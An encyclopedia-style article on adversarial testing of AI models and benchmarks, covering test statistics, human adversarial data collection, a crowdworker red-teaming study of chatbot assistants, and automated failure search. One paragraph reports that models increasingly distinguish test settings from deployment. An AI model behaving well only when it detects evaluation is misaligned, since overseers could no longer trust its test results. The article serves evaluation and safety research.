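# Repeated adversarial testing of AI models and datasets

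## What a single validation measures and what it misses

In repeated adversarial testing of artificial intelligence (AI) systems, people and programs search for inputs that a system gets wrong, confirm that the errors are real, repair the system and search again. They check the test's questions and official answers in the same way, since these can also contain mistakes. Developers use the method on language models (the programs behind chatbots, which produce text), AI agents that carry out tasks on a computer, and systems that read medical images or drive cars. It supplements one-off validation, an older and simpler procedure in which developers measure a model once, on a fixed set of test cases, before they release it or publish a result about it.

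### The held-out test

Suppose a clinic wants a program to read patients' messages and mark the ones that need an answer the same day. The clinic gathers 50,000 old messages, and nurses label each one "urgent" or "can wait". Developers shuffle the messages and use most of them as the training set. A training program adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers on this set mostly agree with the nurses' labels. The developers withhold the other messages until the model is finished, then run it on them. Its accuracy is the share of these withheld messages on which it agrees with the nurses.

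Withholding data matters because a model can score perfectly on material it has already seen without having learned anything useful. The *Generalization* chapter of *Dive into Deep Learning*, a free online textbook, compares such a model to a student who memorises the answers to past exams, and who gets full marks if the old questions return but may freeze at a new one. Developers therefore usually split the data into three parts. They train the model on the first, compare versions of it on the second, confusingly named the validation set, and save the third, the test set, for the version they choose. If they chose a version by its test score, luck on those particular messages would influence the choice, and the chosen version's score would tend to be too high.

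The test error (wrong answers divided by n, the number of test messages) estimates the model's true error rate e, the share it would get wrong in an endless stream of messages from the same source. Nobody can observe e directly. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification* shows how close the estimate is likely to be. Chance typically throws the test error off by one standard deviation, √(e(1 − e)/n), which is at most √(0.25/n). Reducing that maximum to one percentage point takes 2,500 test messages. Fitting two standard deviations into one point, for roughly 95% confidence, takes 10,000. Halving the uncertainty requires labelling four times as many messages. The calculation holds only if the test messages and the messages of later use come independently from the same source.

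A benchmark opens this procedure to a whole field. Someone publishes a dataset and a scoring rule, and developers compete for the best score. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes a recipe in which developers may use the training set however they like, and models are ranked by their scores on the test set. A static benchmark is a published test set whose questions do not change. In a dynamic benchmark, the organisers add or replace questions over time, often in response to what current models get wrong.

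A held-out test misses failures because its score is an average, the test is small and may itself be wrong, and inputs, users and models change afterwards.

### Averages and subgroups

Say the clinic's model is 95% accurate overall. In 2% of messages, though, a relative writes on the patient's behalf ("my father has had a tight chest since breakfast"), and the model, which learned mostly from patients writing about themselves, is right on only 40% of these. Such a part of the input population is a subgroup, and its share of all inputs is its prevalence. Overall accuracy is the average of the separate accuracies, weighted by prevalence. With a for the accuracy on all other messages,

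0.02 × 0.40 + 0.98 × a = 0.95

so a = 0.942 / 0.98, or about 96.1%. In 10,000 messages, 200 come from relatives and the model gets 120 of them wrong; it gets 380 of the other 9,800 wrong. Relatives send one message in fifty and account for almost one error in four.

The model's errors on relatives' messages barely change its overall accuracy. If it handled those messages as well as the rest, its overall accuracy would be 96.1% instead of 95%, and on a test of 1,000 messages that difference is within the range expected from chance (two standard deviations are about 1.4 points). Even a model that got every message in a subgroup wrong would lose no more overall accuracy than the subgroup's share of the messages, which is two points here.

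Oakden-Rayner and Carneiro (2019) named the problem in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. Hidden stratification means that a dataset contains subsets nobody has recognised, while the larger subsets dominate measures such as accuracy. The obvious remedy is to score the subgroups separately, as *Recommendations on test datasets for evaluating AI solutions in pathology* (2022) advises for programs that read images of tissue. This requires someone to think of each subgroup first, which takes close knowledge of how people will use the system. It also requires enough data from each subgroup. A test of 1,000 messages holds about 20 from relatives, so an accuracy of 40% measured on them is uncertain by some 22 points in either direction. There can also be more subgroups than messages in the test, since ten yes-or-no features, such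 as whether a message is from a relative, dictated, or in a second language, define 1,024 combinations.

A failure mode is a recognisable group of inputs on which a model performs below an acceptable level. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, make this exact with two thresholds. Write μ(S) for the prevalence of a subgroup S and V(S) for the model's average score on it. Then S is a failure mode if

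μ(S) ≥ ε and V(S) < q

where ε is the smallest prevalence that counts and q the lowest acceptable score. Without the floor ε, a handful of wrongly sorted messages would already make a failure mode, and practically every model would have one. If the clinic sets ε at 1% and q at 80%, the relatives' messages qualify. If it sets ε at 5%, they no longer qualify on their own. Statistics cannot settle that choice, because it amounts to deciding how small a group of patients the clinic is prepared to overlook.

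### The small test

Some failures are so serious that a model's average performance is of little interest. The clinic can tolerate a model that sometimes marks a routine message as urgent, but not one that marks a probable heart attack as "can wait". If the developers run 1,000 test messages and see no failure of that kind, how often might it still happen?

Let p be the true rate of the failure per message. One message passes without it with probability 1 − p, and n independent messages all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a clean test becomes. The usual convention draws the line at the value of p for which a clean test would have had only a 5% chance:

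(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. So n × p is about 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if 1,000 tests produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, and 1,000 tests without a failure are not enough to distinguish these possibilities.

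Medical researchers face the same problem when no patient in a small trial has a particular side effect. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give the exact limit as 1 − α^(1/n), where α is the 0.05 above, and warn against inferring from limited data that a treatment is harmless. For 1,000 tests the exact limit is 0.299%, so the shortcut is almost exact; a stricter α of 0.01 raises the limit to 0.46%. The rule also holds within subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for age and gender groups in drug trials, but the limits there are very loose. If only ten of the clinic's 1,000 test messages describe chest pain, a clean result on those ten is still compatible, by the exact formula, with a 26% failure rate on such messages.

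By the same rule, a developer would need about three million tests without a failure, each with an answer that someone has checked, to show that a failure occurs less than once in a million uses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, put typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, compared with billions a day for deployed language models, and propose a way to forecast rare failures from these smaller sets. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 uses has about a 1% chance of appearing in 1,000 tests, but it will happen about ten times in a million uses.

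Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce ninety-nine safe answers and then a dangerous one. A tester who tries the prompt once will probably miss the dangerous one.

### Change after the test

Suppose the clinic opens a service for elderly patients whose children manage their appointments, and relatives' messages rise from 2% to 20% of the total. Overall accuracy would fall ten points, to about 85% (0.20 × 0.40 + 0.80 × 0.961), even though the model hasn't changed.

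That is a change in the mix of inputs, which Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* distinguishes from label shift and concept shift. In label shift, the proportions of the answers change, as when a flu season makes urgent messages more common. In concept shift, the definition of the right answer changes, as when the clinic decides that any fever in pregnancy now needs a same-day reply, so a response that was correct last month is an error today. Once the inputs have shifted, the old score supports no conclusion about the new inputs without an assumption about how they relate to the old ones.

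Users also adapt. Patients learn which words bring a quick reply and start to use them. Attackers on public AI systems adapt in a similar way, and *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) contrasts their changing tactics with testing that happens only in episodes before release. Developers retrain the model, rewrite its instructions or connect it to new tools, so the old score belongs to a version that is no longer running. Behaviour can also differ between testing and deployment without any change over time. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now more often distinguish test settings from real deployment, so good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of good behaviour in deployment.

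Static benchmarks become less informative over time. Their questions circulate on the internet, where developers collect training data. The presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data is called contamination, and it means the model may have memorised the answers. Even without contamination, models improve until the leading ones all score close to the ceiling and the test no longer separates them, which is called saturation. In *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) attribute such ceiling effects to giving every model the same items, and propose a test that grows when a new model falls outside its range.

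### Errors in the test

The calculations so far treated the nurses' labels as correct. Those labels are the answer key, and wrong or disputed entries in it are called label noise. Suppose the nurses mislabelled 3% of 10,000 test messages at random, and the model is right on 95%. The model and the key then disagree on 770 messages, because the model is wrong on 485 of them and the key is wrong on the other 285. Both are wrong on another 15 messages, and since there are only two possible labels, they agree and the model's errors are counted as correct answers. The measured accuracy is therefore 92.3%. Of the 770 apparent failures, 37% are errors in the key, and a developer who corrected the model on all 770 would be training it on 285 wrong labels.

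Errors that follow a pattern can do more harm than random ones. If a hurried nurse tended to mark relatives' messages "can wait", and the model learned the same pattern from the training labels, its answers would match the nurse's labels and the failure would be counted as a success. When the output is free text or an agent's series of actions, the scoring program that decides whether it counts as a success can also introduce errors. This program, either ordinary code or a second AI model, may reject a good answer in unexpected wording or accept a bad one.

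### The testing cycle

A larger random test would catch more of the rare failures, but 49 of every 50 messages that the nurses labelled would have nothing to do with relatives. Testers can find failures with less labelling by looking where failure seems likely. They do this with adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone wrote, chose or searched for because a model fails on them, though the correct answer is clear to people. Red teaming is a deliberate attempt by people or programs to make a system behave badly, so that its developers can repair the fault. Zhou and colleagues treat red teaming as the extreme case of adaptive testing, in which earlier results decide which case comes next and when to stop. Results from such tests no longer estimate an average. If a tester hunts for difficult messages and the model is wrong on half of them, its error rate across all messages is not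 necessarily 50%.

One round of the cycle at the clinic might begin with a tester who suspects that the model makes mistakes when the writer is not the patient. The tester writes thirty urgent-sounding messages as if from patients' sons and daughters, and the model marks eighteen of them "can wait". Two nurses who have not seen the model's answers verify the eighteen. Fifteen clearly needed a same-day reply, and the tester drops the other three as ambiguous. To repair the fault, the developers add several hundred real messages from relatives to the training set, keep the fifteen confirmed failures out of it, and train a new version. They retest this version on new messages from relatives, on the fifteen failures, and on the ordinary held-out test in case the repair has damaged something else. The fifteen failures also become the start of a regression suite, a stored set of past failures that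 the developers will run on every new version. While checking the labels, a nurse notices that some relatives' messages in the original test set are also marked wrongly, so the clinic renews the test by correcting the key and adding cases from the current month's mail. The next round starts with another search, because the retrained model may fail where the old one did not.

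## People writing examples that a model gets wrong

The tester at the clinic wrote thirty messages as if from patients' relatives and found fifteen failures. Researchers also pay people to do this kind of search, in a procedure called human adversarial data collection. Many people write inputs with a model in the loop, which means it answers live while they write, and other people check what they find. The usual measure is the fooling rate, the share of submitted inputs that the model gets wrong and independent people confirm as valid. At the clinic, the fooling rate was 50%.

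### Origins

In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2015) challenged people to find a predictive model's "unknown unknowns", the cases it gets wrong with high confidence. Ordinary monitoring tends to miss these errors because staff review only the cases where the model has low confidence.

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested programs that answer questions about a short text. They added a sentence to the text that seemed relevant to the question but did not change the correct answer, and the programs' scores fell sharply.

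"Build it, break it, fix it" began as a computer security contest in which teams write software, attack one another's programs and repair the faults. Ettinger and colleagues adapted it to programs that process language in 2017. In 2019, Dinan and colleagues applied it to chatbot safety. They asked crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, to write comments that a model for detecting offensive language would misclassify, and then retrained the model on those comments.

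### How a round works

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) used this approach in *Adversarial NLI* to build a large dataset over three rounds. In natural language inference (NLI), a model receives a passage and a claim and must decide whether the claim, given the passage, is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither.

A crowdworker receives a passage of a few sentences and one of the three labels, and writes a claim for which that label is right. The model answers immediately, and the writer sees the probability it gave to each label. If the model is right, the writer tries again on the same passage, up to five times in round 1 and up to ten in later rounds. If the model is wrong, the writer explains why it might have failed, and two other workers label the claim. The failure is confirmed if both agree with the writer, and a third worker breaks the tie if only one does. The checkers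 can also overrule the writer by agreeing on a different label, and the researchers discard any claim without agreement on a label. Writers earn a bonus for each confirmed failure, and their pay rises as the rounds become harder.

One passage was a news report about a motorcyclist who left the road and hit a lamppost. The writer claimed that the lamppost was stationary. Both checkers agreed this was definitely correct, since lampposts don't move, but the model had answered "neither".

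The test set for each round contains only confirmed failures. Some come from writers whose work never enters the training data, so a model cannot score well on them by learning one person's writing habits. The training set is much larger and also includes claims the model got right. Only about 16,000 of the roughly 169,000 examples in the whole dataset are confirmed failures.

Between rounds, the researchers trained a stronger model on the examples they had collected. Round 1 used BERT, a language model from 2018. For the later rounds, they trained several copies of its successor, RoBERTa, from different random starting points and picked one at random for each turn, so that writers could not exploit the quirks of a single copy. The fooling rate fell from 18.3% in round 1 to 8.1% in round 2, then rose slightly to 8.6% in round 3, when the researchers added news, fiction, court transcripts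 and instructions to the Wikipedia passages used in earlier rounds. On the Wikipedia passages alone, the rate fell again, to 6.9%.

### Reading questions and hate speech

In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) varied the model and kept the rest of the procedure the same. Their writers wrote questions about a Wikipedia passage and highlighted the answer in the text. One group worked against BiDAF, an older reading program, another against BERT and a third against RoBERTa. Each group continued until it had produced 12,000 questions that its model got wrong.

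An answer to such a question can be partly right, so the researchers needed a rule for what counts as an error. They used the F1 score, which combines precision P, the share of the model's words that appear in the writer's answer, with recall R, the share of the writer's words that appear in the model's answer:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the writer highlights "New York" and the model answers "New York City", then precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8. Any F1 score above 0.4 counted as a win for the model, so this writer would have to try again.

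Writers produced questions that BiDAF got wrong on 59.4% of attempts, compared with 47.1% for BERT and 44.0% for RoBERTa. These rates include questions that nobody else could answer. Three more people tried each validation and test question, and the researchers kept it if at least one of them gave a matching answer. About 88% of the questions written against BiDAF passed, compared with 83% of those written against RoBERTa. If the same shares of all the questions passed, counting only those would lower the rates to about 52% for BiDAF and 36% for RoBERTa.

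In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) applied the method to hate speech detection, in which a model labels statements as hateful or not. They hired and trained twenty annotators, had two experts oversee the work, and produced 41,255 entries in four rounds. From round 2 onwards, half of the entries were small edits of existing ones that reversed the correct label, for example by changing the target of an insult from an ethnic group to the local council. A model that reacts mainly to hostile words will get one of the two versions wrong.

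The share of entries that the model misclassified fell from 54.7% to 27.7%, with almost no change between rounds 3 and 4. Vidgen and colleagues warn that this rate may understate the models' improvement, because the annotators were also getting better at writing entries that caused errors. In the three rounds for which the team recorded the type of hate, the model misclassified 18.2% of threats and 46.4% of subtle or implicit abuse.

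| Collection | Model in the loop | Inputs that fooled it | Result when other people checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial NLI, round 1 | BERT | 18.3% | 86.1% agreement with the writer |
| Adversarial NLI, round 2 | RoBERTa | 8.1% | 84.6% agreement |
| Adversarial NLI, round 3 | RoBERTa | 8.6% | 83.9% agreement |
| Beat the AI | BiDAF | 59.4% (before checking) | human F1 of 78.5% |
| Beat the AI | BERT | 47.1% (before checking) | human F1 of 76.9% |
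| Beat the AI | RoBERTa | 44.0% (before checking) | human F1 of 73.7% |
| Hate speech, round 1 | RoBERTa | 54.7% | no agreement figure |
| Hate speech, round 2 | RoBERTa | 34.3% | agreement (alpha) of 0.82 |
| Hate speech, round 3 | RoBERTa | 27.8% | alpha of 0.55 |
| Hate speech, round 4 | RoBERTa | 27.7% | alpha of 0.52 |

Alpha measures agreement, with 1 being perfect and 0 being chance level. The rates are not comparable between collections because the tasks, writers and rules differ. All the models are also small and old by current standards, so the trends within each collection are more informative than the percentages.

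### Dynabench and its successors

Each of these teams needed a website that could run a model fast enough to respond to a writer in real time. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) introduced a shared one. On this platform, a writer submits an example, sees the model's prediction and can inspect which words influenced it most. Other people then verify the example. The platform opened with four tasks and about 268,000 examples, most of them from the three collections above. The fourth task was sentiment analysis, which means classifying text as positive, negative or neutral. For this task, the team found that people who edited a sentence from a real review wrote more varied examples than people who started from scratch.

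In the Dynabench paper, Kiela and colleagues report confirmed error rates of between 33% and 44% for the four tasks and conclude that language processing is far from solved. Those rates call for caution because two of them are higher than earlier figures, and they do not explain why. They give 33.2% for natural language inference, where Nie and colleagues had reported 9.5% over their three rounds, and 43.9% for hate speech, where Vidgen and colleagues had reported 36.6%.

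In 2022 the platform gained Dynatask, which generates the web pages and model hosting for a new task from a short configuration file. MLCommons, an industry consortium that maintains AI benchmarks, took over the platform the same year.

Kiela and colleagues expected ordinary crowdworkers to find fewer and fewer errors, and predicted that experts in language would become essential. Later collections did use experts, including experts in other fields. For *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of very difficult academic questions, Phan and colleagues invited specialists in many subjects to contribute questions. The researchers tested each question on several leading language models, and experts reviewed the ones that the models got wrong.

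### Red teaming without an answer key

Unlike these tasks, a conversation with a chatbot usually has no correct answer that a second person can check, and people may disagree about whether a reply is harmful at all. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early attempt at Anthropic, an AI company, to collect failures in such conversations.

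Researchers recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States and asked them to make an AI assistant behave badly in open-ended conversation. At each turn the assistant produced two replies, and the worker chose the more harmful one. This gave the worker two chances per turn to catch a bad reply and showed the researchers which replies people considered worse. At the end the worker rated the attack from 0 ("Not successful") to 4 ("Very successful"). The researchers deliberately let the workers decide what counted as harm.

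The researchers trained a second model on the workers' choices to score how harmless a reply is. They used this scorer to build two of the four types of assistant. One produced sixteen replies and kept the two with the best scores. The other was trained through reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for replies that scored well. The remaining two were a plain language model and a model given example conversations that showed it how to be helpful, honest and harmless. Each type came in three sizes, and workers did not know which assistant they had.

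After 38,961 attacks, the assistant that chose among sixteen replies was the hardest to attack at every size, though often because it was evasive. The assistant trained by reinforcement learning became harder to attack as it grew, while the other three types showed no such trend. The example conversations made almost no difference, although they had appeared to work well in the same company's earlier results on fixed tests. A developer relying on those tests alone would have overestimated how much protection the examples gave.

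The measurement of success is weaker than in the collections with an answer key. Ganguli and colleagues used the attackers' ratings and the harmlessness score. Neither is independent, because the attackers were judging their own work and the scorer had already been used to build two of the assistants it was grading.

### Repetition, cost and doubtful labels

Writers who are paid for each example a model gets wrong have a reason to repeat whatever worked last time. In the hate speech project, some annotators reused one sentence pattern and changed only the group it named, partly to cover many groups and partly to raise their success rate. These entries were of little use for training, because a model can learn to recognise the pattern without learning anything else about hate speech. Vidgen and colleagues banned such templates after round 2. They also found that a model did much better on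 entries from annotators whose other work it had trained on than on entries from annotators new to it, so part of what it had learned was evidently the style of particular annotators.

Examples can lack variety even when many people write them. In Ganguli and colleagues' study, about 50 of the workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks. In Adversarial NLI, more than a third of the round 1 failures that an expert examined involved numbers, mostly dates and ages. The passages came from Wikipedia, where articles tend to open with dates, so this may reflect the passages as much as a weakness of the model.

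Valid failures also become more expensive as the model improves. Let w be the price of one written attempt and k the price of one check. Let u be the share of attempts on which the model disagrees with the writer, and v the fooling rate. If two people check every disagreement, each confirmed failure costs

(w + 2uk) / v

In round 1 of Adversarial NLI, the model's answer differed from the writer's label in 29.7% of attempts, and checkers confirmed a model error in 18.3% of attempts. In round 2, these rates fell to 16.6% and 8.1%. If each attempt cost an illustrative 20 cents and each apparent failure needed two 5-cent checks, a confirmed failure would cost about $1.25 in round 1 and $2.70 in round 2. Tie-breaking checks would add a little more. Nie and colleagues also report that writers' average time per confirmed example rose from 199 seconds in round 1 to 355 seconds in round 2.

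Kiela and colleagues estimate that Adversarial NLI examples cost an average of about $1.00 each to write and check, compared with $0.50 and $0.64 for two ordinary datasets on the same task. They argue that the extra cost may be worthwhile if adversarial datasets remain useful for longer.

The labels become less certain as the model improves, because the writers' mistakes make up a larger share of its apparent failures. Suppose a task has two possible labels and writers choose the wrong one for 5% of their inputs. If the model is wrong on 20% of inputs and its errors are unrelated to the writers', then 10,000 inputs produce 1,900 real failures and 400 false ones, in which the model is right and the writer wrong. If later training lowers the model's error rate to 5%, both numbers become 475. Half of the apparent failures are then the writers' mistakes, even though the writers' error rate hasn't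 changed.

Nie and colleagues found that checkers failed to confirm 38% of the apparent model failures in round 1 and 51% in each of the next two rounds. People who skip this check to save money may therefore end up with more wrong labels than real failures.

Checking cannot settle every case. Agreement among the hate speech annotators dropped from 0.82 in round 2 to 0.55 in round 3, when they began to base entries on real hateful material and wrote more of the subtle abuse that people tend to disagree about. In *Beat the AI*, human scores fell as the model in the loop got stronger. People are more likely to find a question difficult or ambiguous if a good model gets it wrong, so a test made of such questions measures some of that ambiguity along with the model's weaknesses.

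### The loss of ordinary cases

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, accept that existing benchmarks were failing but reject adversarial collection as the remedy. They argue that a benchmark should test the whole range of skills a task requires. A set of examples chosen because a model gets them wrong leaves out whatever that model already does well, including skills that any competent system needs. A later model could lose one of those skills without its score changing.

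A model can also score higher on such a benchmark by being different without being better. Suppose two models sort the clinic's messages, each is wrong on 5% of them, and they never fail on the same message. If the test consists of the first model's failures, that model scores 0% and the other scores 100%, although they are equally accurate. Bowman and Dahl point out that developers could exploit this, for instance by avoiding the training data of the model in the loop so that their own model makes different mistakes.

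*Beat the AI* provides some evidence for the loss of coverage. Compared with the standard dataset on which the three models were trained, its dataset has fewer questions that begin with "when" or "how", and fewer answers that are dates, names or numbers, which models of the time were good at finding. But Bartolo and colleagues judged the questions written against a model more diverse overall, with more paraphrase and more steps of reasoning.

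Kiela and colleagues concede that adversarial collection can produce an unnatural mix of inputs, but argue that the worst case matters more than average performance for a system that people rely on. They recommend combining adversarial examples with ordinary ones, preferably from natural sources, and evaluating new models on every earlier round as well as on good static tests. This meets the objection about coverage if the ordinary test is large and reliably labelled, as Bowman and Dahl wanted.

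Their own alternative also has a drawback, because it can require a lot of data. They estimate that a few thousand reliable examples can detect an improvement from 80% to 81% accuracy, but that detecting one from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many. They still suggest some adversarial work, in the form of occasional competitions that compare how hard it is to find valid failures in each of several systems. Every model faces its own attackers, so none gains an advantage just by making different mistakes.

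### Unfairness to the model in the loop

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested whether the choice of model distorts the results. Most of their experiments used adversarial filtering, in which a program makes a dataset harder by removing the examples that are easy for a chosen model. They could repeat this cheaply with 18 models on four datasets, which would have been far too expensive with human writers.

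Stronger filtering models produced harder tests for nearly every model. On one inference dataset, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after the strongest model filtered it. But the models' ranking depended on which model did the filtering. Some of this instability is expected, because when all the scores lie between 35% and 45%, a few answers can move a model several places. It is harder to explain by chance why a model that took a test filtered by the same underlying model usually fell several places in the ranking and never rose. The filters also kept a disproportionate number of examples on which human annotators had disagreed.

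A similar effect appears in Adversarial NLI. RoBERTa is the stronger model on ordinary inference questions, with about 91% accuracy to BERT's 86%. In round 2, people wrote questions to fool a version of RoBERTa. That version scored 19.3% on the round 2 test, while BERT, which had also trained on the round 1 data, scored 32.6%. Guessing would score 33%. BERT's higher score is weak evidence of its ability, since the test consists of questions that RoBERTa gets wrong.

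Bartolo and colleagues found that some failures are specific to a single training run. They retrained BERT on the same data, changing only the random starting point and the order of the examples, and the new copy correctly answered about 19% of the questions that the original had gotten wrong. It still got the rest wrong, so most of the failures reflected weaknesses that the two copies shared.

The usual response is to put several models in the loop. Nie and colleagues chose randomly among copies of RoBERTa, which makes it harder for writers to exploit one copy but cannot remove a bias against RoBERTa as a whole, as the scores above show. Kiela and colleagues used two models of different design in a fourth round of natural language inference. They admit that nobody can include models that don't yet exist, and assume that a varied group of good models will fail on much the same inputs as future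 ones.

Phang and colleagues agree that a mixed group of models might reduce the unfairness, but they expect it not to reduce the surplus of disputed examples, which appeared with every model they used as a filter. They had only two human-written collections to examine and draw no firm conclusion about them. They advise testing a wide range of models and not judging a test's difficulty by the score of the model used to make it.

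## Generating tests by template and by automated search

People write adversarial examples slowly and often repeat themselves. A program can fill in a sentence template hundreds of times a second, and it can use a model's earlier answers to decide what to try next.

### Designed tests

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) borrowed a practice from software engineers, who check each function of a program separately without looking at its code. Their method, CheckList, arranges tests in a grid. Each row is a capability, such as handling negation, typos, names or the order of events, and each column is a type of test. The tester tries to fill every cell where a test makes sense.

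There are three types of test. A minimum functionality test is a set of simple cases with known answers. In an invariance test, the tester changes something that shouldn't matter, such as a place name, and checks that the model's answer stays the same. In a directional expectation test, the tester makes a change that should either move the answer in one direction or leave it the same. For example, a clinic could check that adding "and now he can't breathe" to a message never makes the model rate it as less urgent. Invariance and directional tests need no labelled data, because they compare two answers from the same model.

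To test negation in sentiment analysis, Ribeiro and colleagues used the template "I {NEGATION} {POSITIVE VERB} the {THING}", which a program fills with every combination of words from three lists. Lists of five negations, six verbs and ten things would give 300 sentences, such as "I didn't love the food". Google's commercial sentiment model failed on 76.4% of the sentences from this template. It also changed its answer in 20.8% of cases when only a place name changed. When the testers added an insult such as "You are lame" to tweets about airlines, the model's score became noticeably more positive in 34.6% of cases.

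Such tests can expose weaknesses that a subgroup score doesn't show. BERT and RoBERTa were right on 91.5% and 93.9% of the held-out film review sentences that contained a negation, but they failed on 74.0% and 30.2% of sentences such as "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great".

To see whether the method helps people find bugs, Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 practitioners two hours to test a model that detects duplicate questions. Six worked without guidance, six received the list of capabilities, and six received the list and the template tools.

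| Average per person | No guidance | Capabilities | Capabilities and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

The list of capabilities accounted for most of the extra bugs. Templates multiplied the number of test cases but added less than one bug per person, which is within the variation between participants. Participants rated the severity of the bugs they found, but an outsider who rated the bugs again reached almost the same totals. The method also helped a Microsoft team whose sentiment model had already been through many rounds of bug reports and fixes. In a session of about five hours, the team ran about 20 new tests and found many bugs it hadn't known about.

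*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) starts from an existing test question instead of a template. An expert makes small changes that usually alter the right answer, such as swapping the order of two events in a passage. The original and its variants form a contrast set. A model is consistent on the set only if it gets every member right, though it may still fail on variants nobody wrote. On DROP, a reading test that involves arithmetic, a strong model's score fell from 79.9 on the original questions to 54.2 on the changed ones, and it was consistent on only 39% of the sets. On the four datasets where the researchers also tested people, human scores fell by at most seven points, so the changes had not simply made those questions unclear. Because the experts write variants without using a model, they avoid the bias against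 one model that Phang and colleagues measured. Each variant usually takes them one to three minutes.

The same idea can also be used to test agents that must follow rules. If an airline allows free cancellation for 24 hours, a tester can submit one cancellation request just before the limit and another just after it. *AdaT²* (2026) describes a method that transforms existing tests for customer service agents in airlines, retail, telecoms and banking to cover both sides of such boundaries.

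### The search loop

A template helps only if someone already suspects the weakness. An automated search can start with less:

1. Collect some starting inputs, such as benchmark questions or past failures.
2. Propose new inputs based on them.
3. Run the model on the new inputs.
4. Score each output by how badly the model did.
5. Verify that the worst cases are valid and that the model really failed.
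6. Keep the worst verified cases.
7. Return to step 2 with these as the new starting inputs, until the budget runs out.

At the clinic, an automated search might start with a message about a father's chest pain that the model marked "can wait". The search would keep the symptoms but change the patient to a mother, a neighbour or the sender herself, then build new tests from the versions the model gets wrong.

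In AdaTest, which Ribeiro and Lundberg introduced in 2022, a language model writes new tests that resemble the ones a person has saved. The person then checks the results, saves the real failures and sorts them into topics, which shape the next suggestions. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023) shows an audit of a sentiment model in progress. The tester had filed six sentences about sanitation jobs under "Profession", and the model had failed on four of them by treating the jobs themselves as negative. AdaTest++, the newer tool in that paper, adds a "Not sure" button for cases where the tester can't say whether the model is wrong.

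According to a survey, *LLM-based NLG Evaluation* (2024), AdaTest makes people five to ten times more effective at finding bugs. They can still miss some. Ribeiro and Lundberg had tested and repaired one model until new failures became hard to find. *Collaborative Development of NLP models* (2023) searched the same model with a different tool and quickly found about five more kinds of bug for each concept it examined, so a search that stops producing failures may have reached the limits of its method.

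Automated proposals can also be invalid. A program that replaces words with near-synonyms might turn "my son has a cold" into "my son has a chilly". It might also replace "numb" with "sore", which makes an urgent message routine but leaves it labeled urgent. *AEON* (2022) describes how such cases cause false alarms in tests of language software. They are especially harmful in a search, because an invalid question often looks like a model failure, and the program will then produce more questions like it.

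### From single failures to groups

Slice discovery methods look for groups among a model's errors, because a developer can't tell what to repair from a list of 500 failures. Domino, which Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues introduced in 2022, first converts each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar images close together. It then groups similar images on which the model makes similar errors, and looks for a phrase that describes each group. In a test on 1,235 weak subgroups that the researchers already knew about, Domino identified 36%. It generates no new inputs, so it can only find groups that already appear in the data.

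*ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) both searches for new failures and groups them. The program starts with questions from an existing benchmark and builds a tree in which each new question is based on an earlier one. In the broad search mode, a language model writes a question on a topic unlike those already covered. In the local mode, it changes names or details in a promising question to see whether the failure recurs.

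The program must decide which question to build on next. For a question v that grew from a parent question u, it calculates

priority(v) = p(v) + β × √(ln N(u) / N(v))

Here p(v) is the share of follow-ups to v that the model got wrong, N(v) and N(u) are the numbers of follow-ups tried so far beneath v and u, and β sets how strongly the program favours questions it has explored little. Suppose β is 0.5 and N(u) is 20. A question with six failures in ten follow-ups has a priority of 0.60 + 0.27 = 0.87. A question with one failure in two follow-ups has a priority of 0.50 + 0.61 = 1.11, so the program tries it next because its failure rate, though lower, is much less certain.

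To limit invalid questions, Huang and colleagues allow only questions with a checkable answer, and the model that writes them can run code and search the web to establish that answer. Another language model then describes each error the tested model makes. The program groups the failures by question and error together, because grouping by question alone would mostly sort them by topic. To describe a group, a language model compares typical failures with borderline ones and with the most similar questions that the tested model got right, which shows roughly where the weakness ends.

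Twelve models tested with five starting benchmarks got between 31% and 90% of the generated questions wrong, though the search was designed to find questions that models fail. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had error rates of 71% to 90%, compared with 38% to 67% on questions from an earlier tool, AutoDetect. The average cost per question stayed below ten cents.

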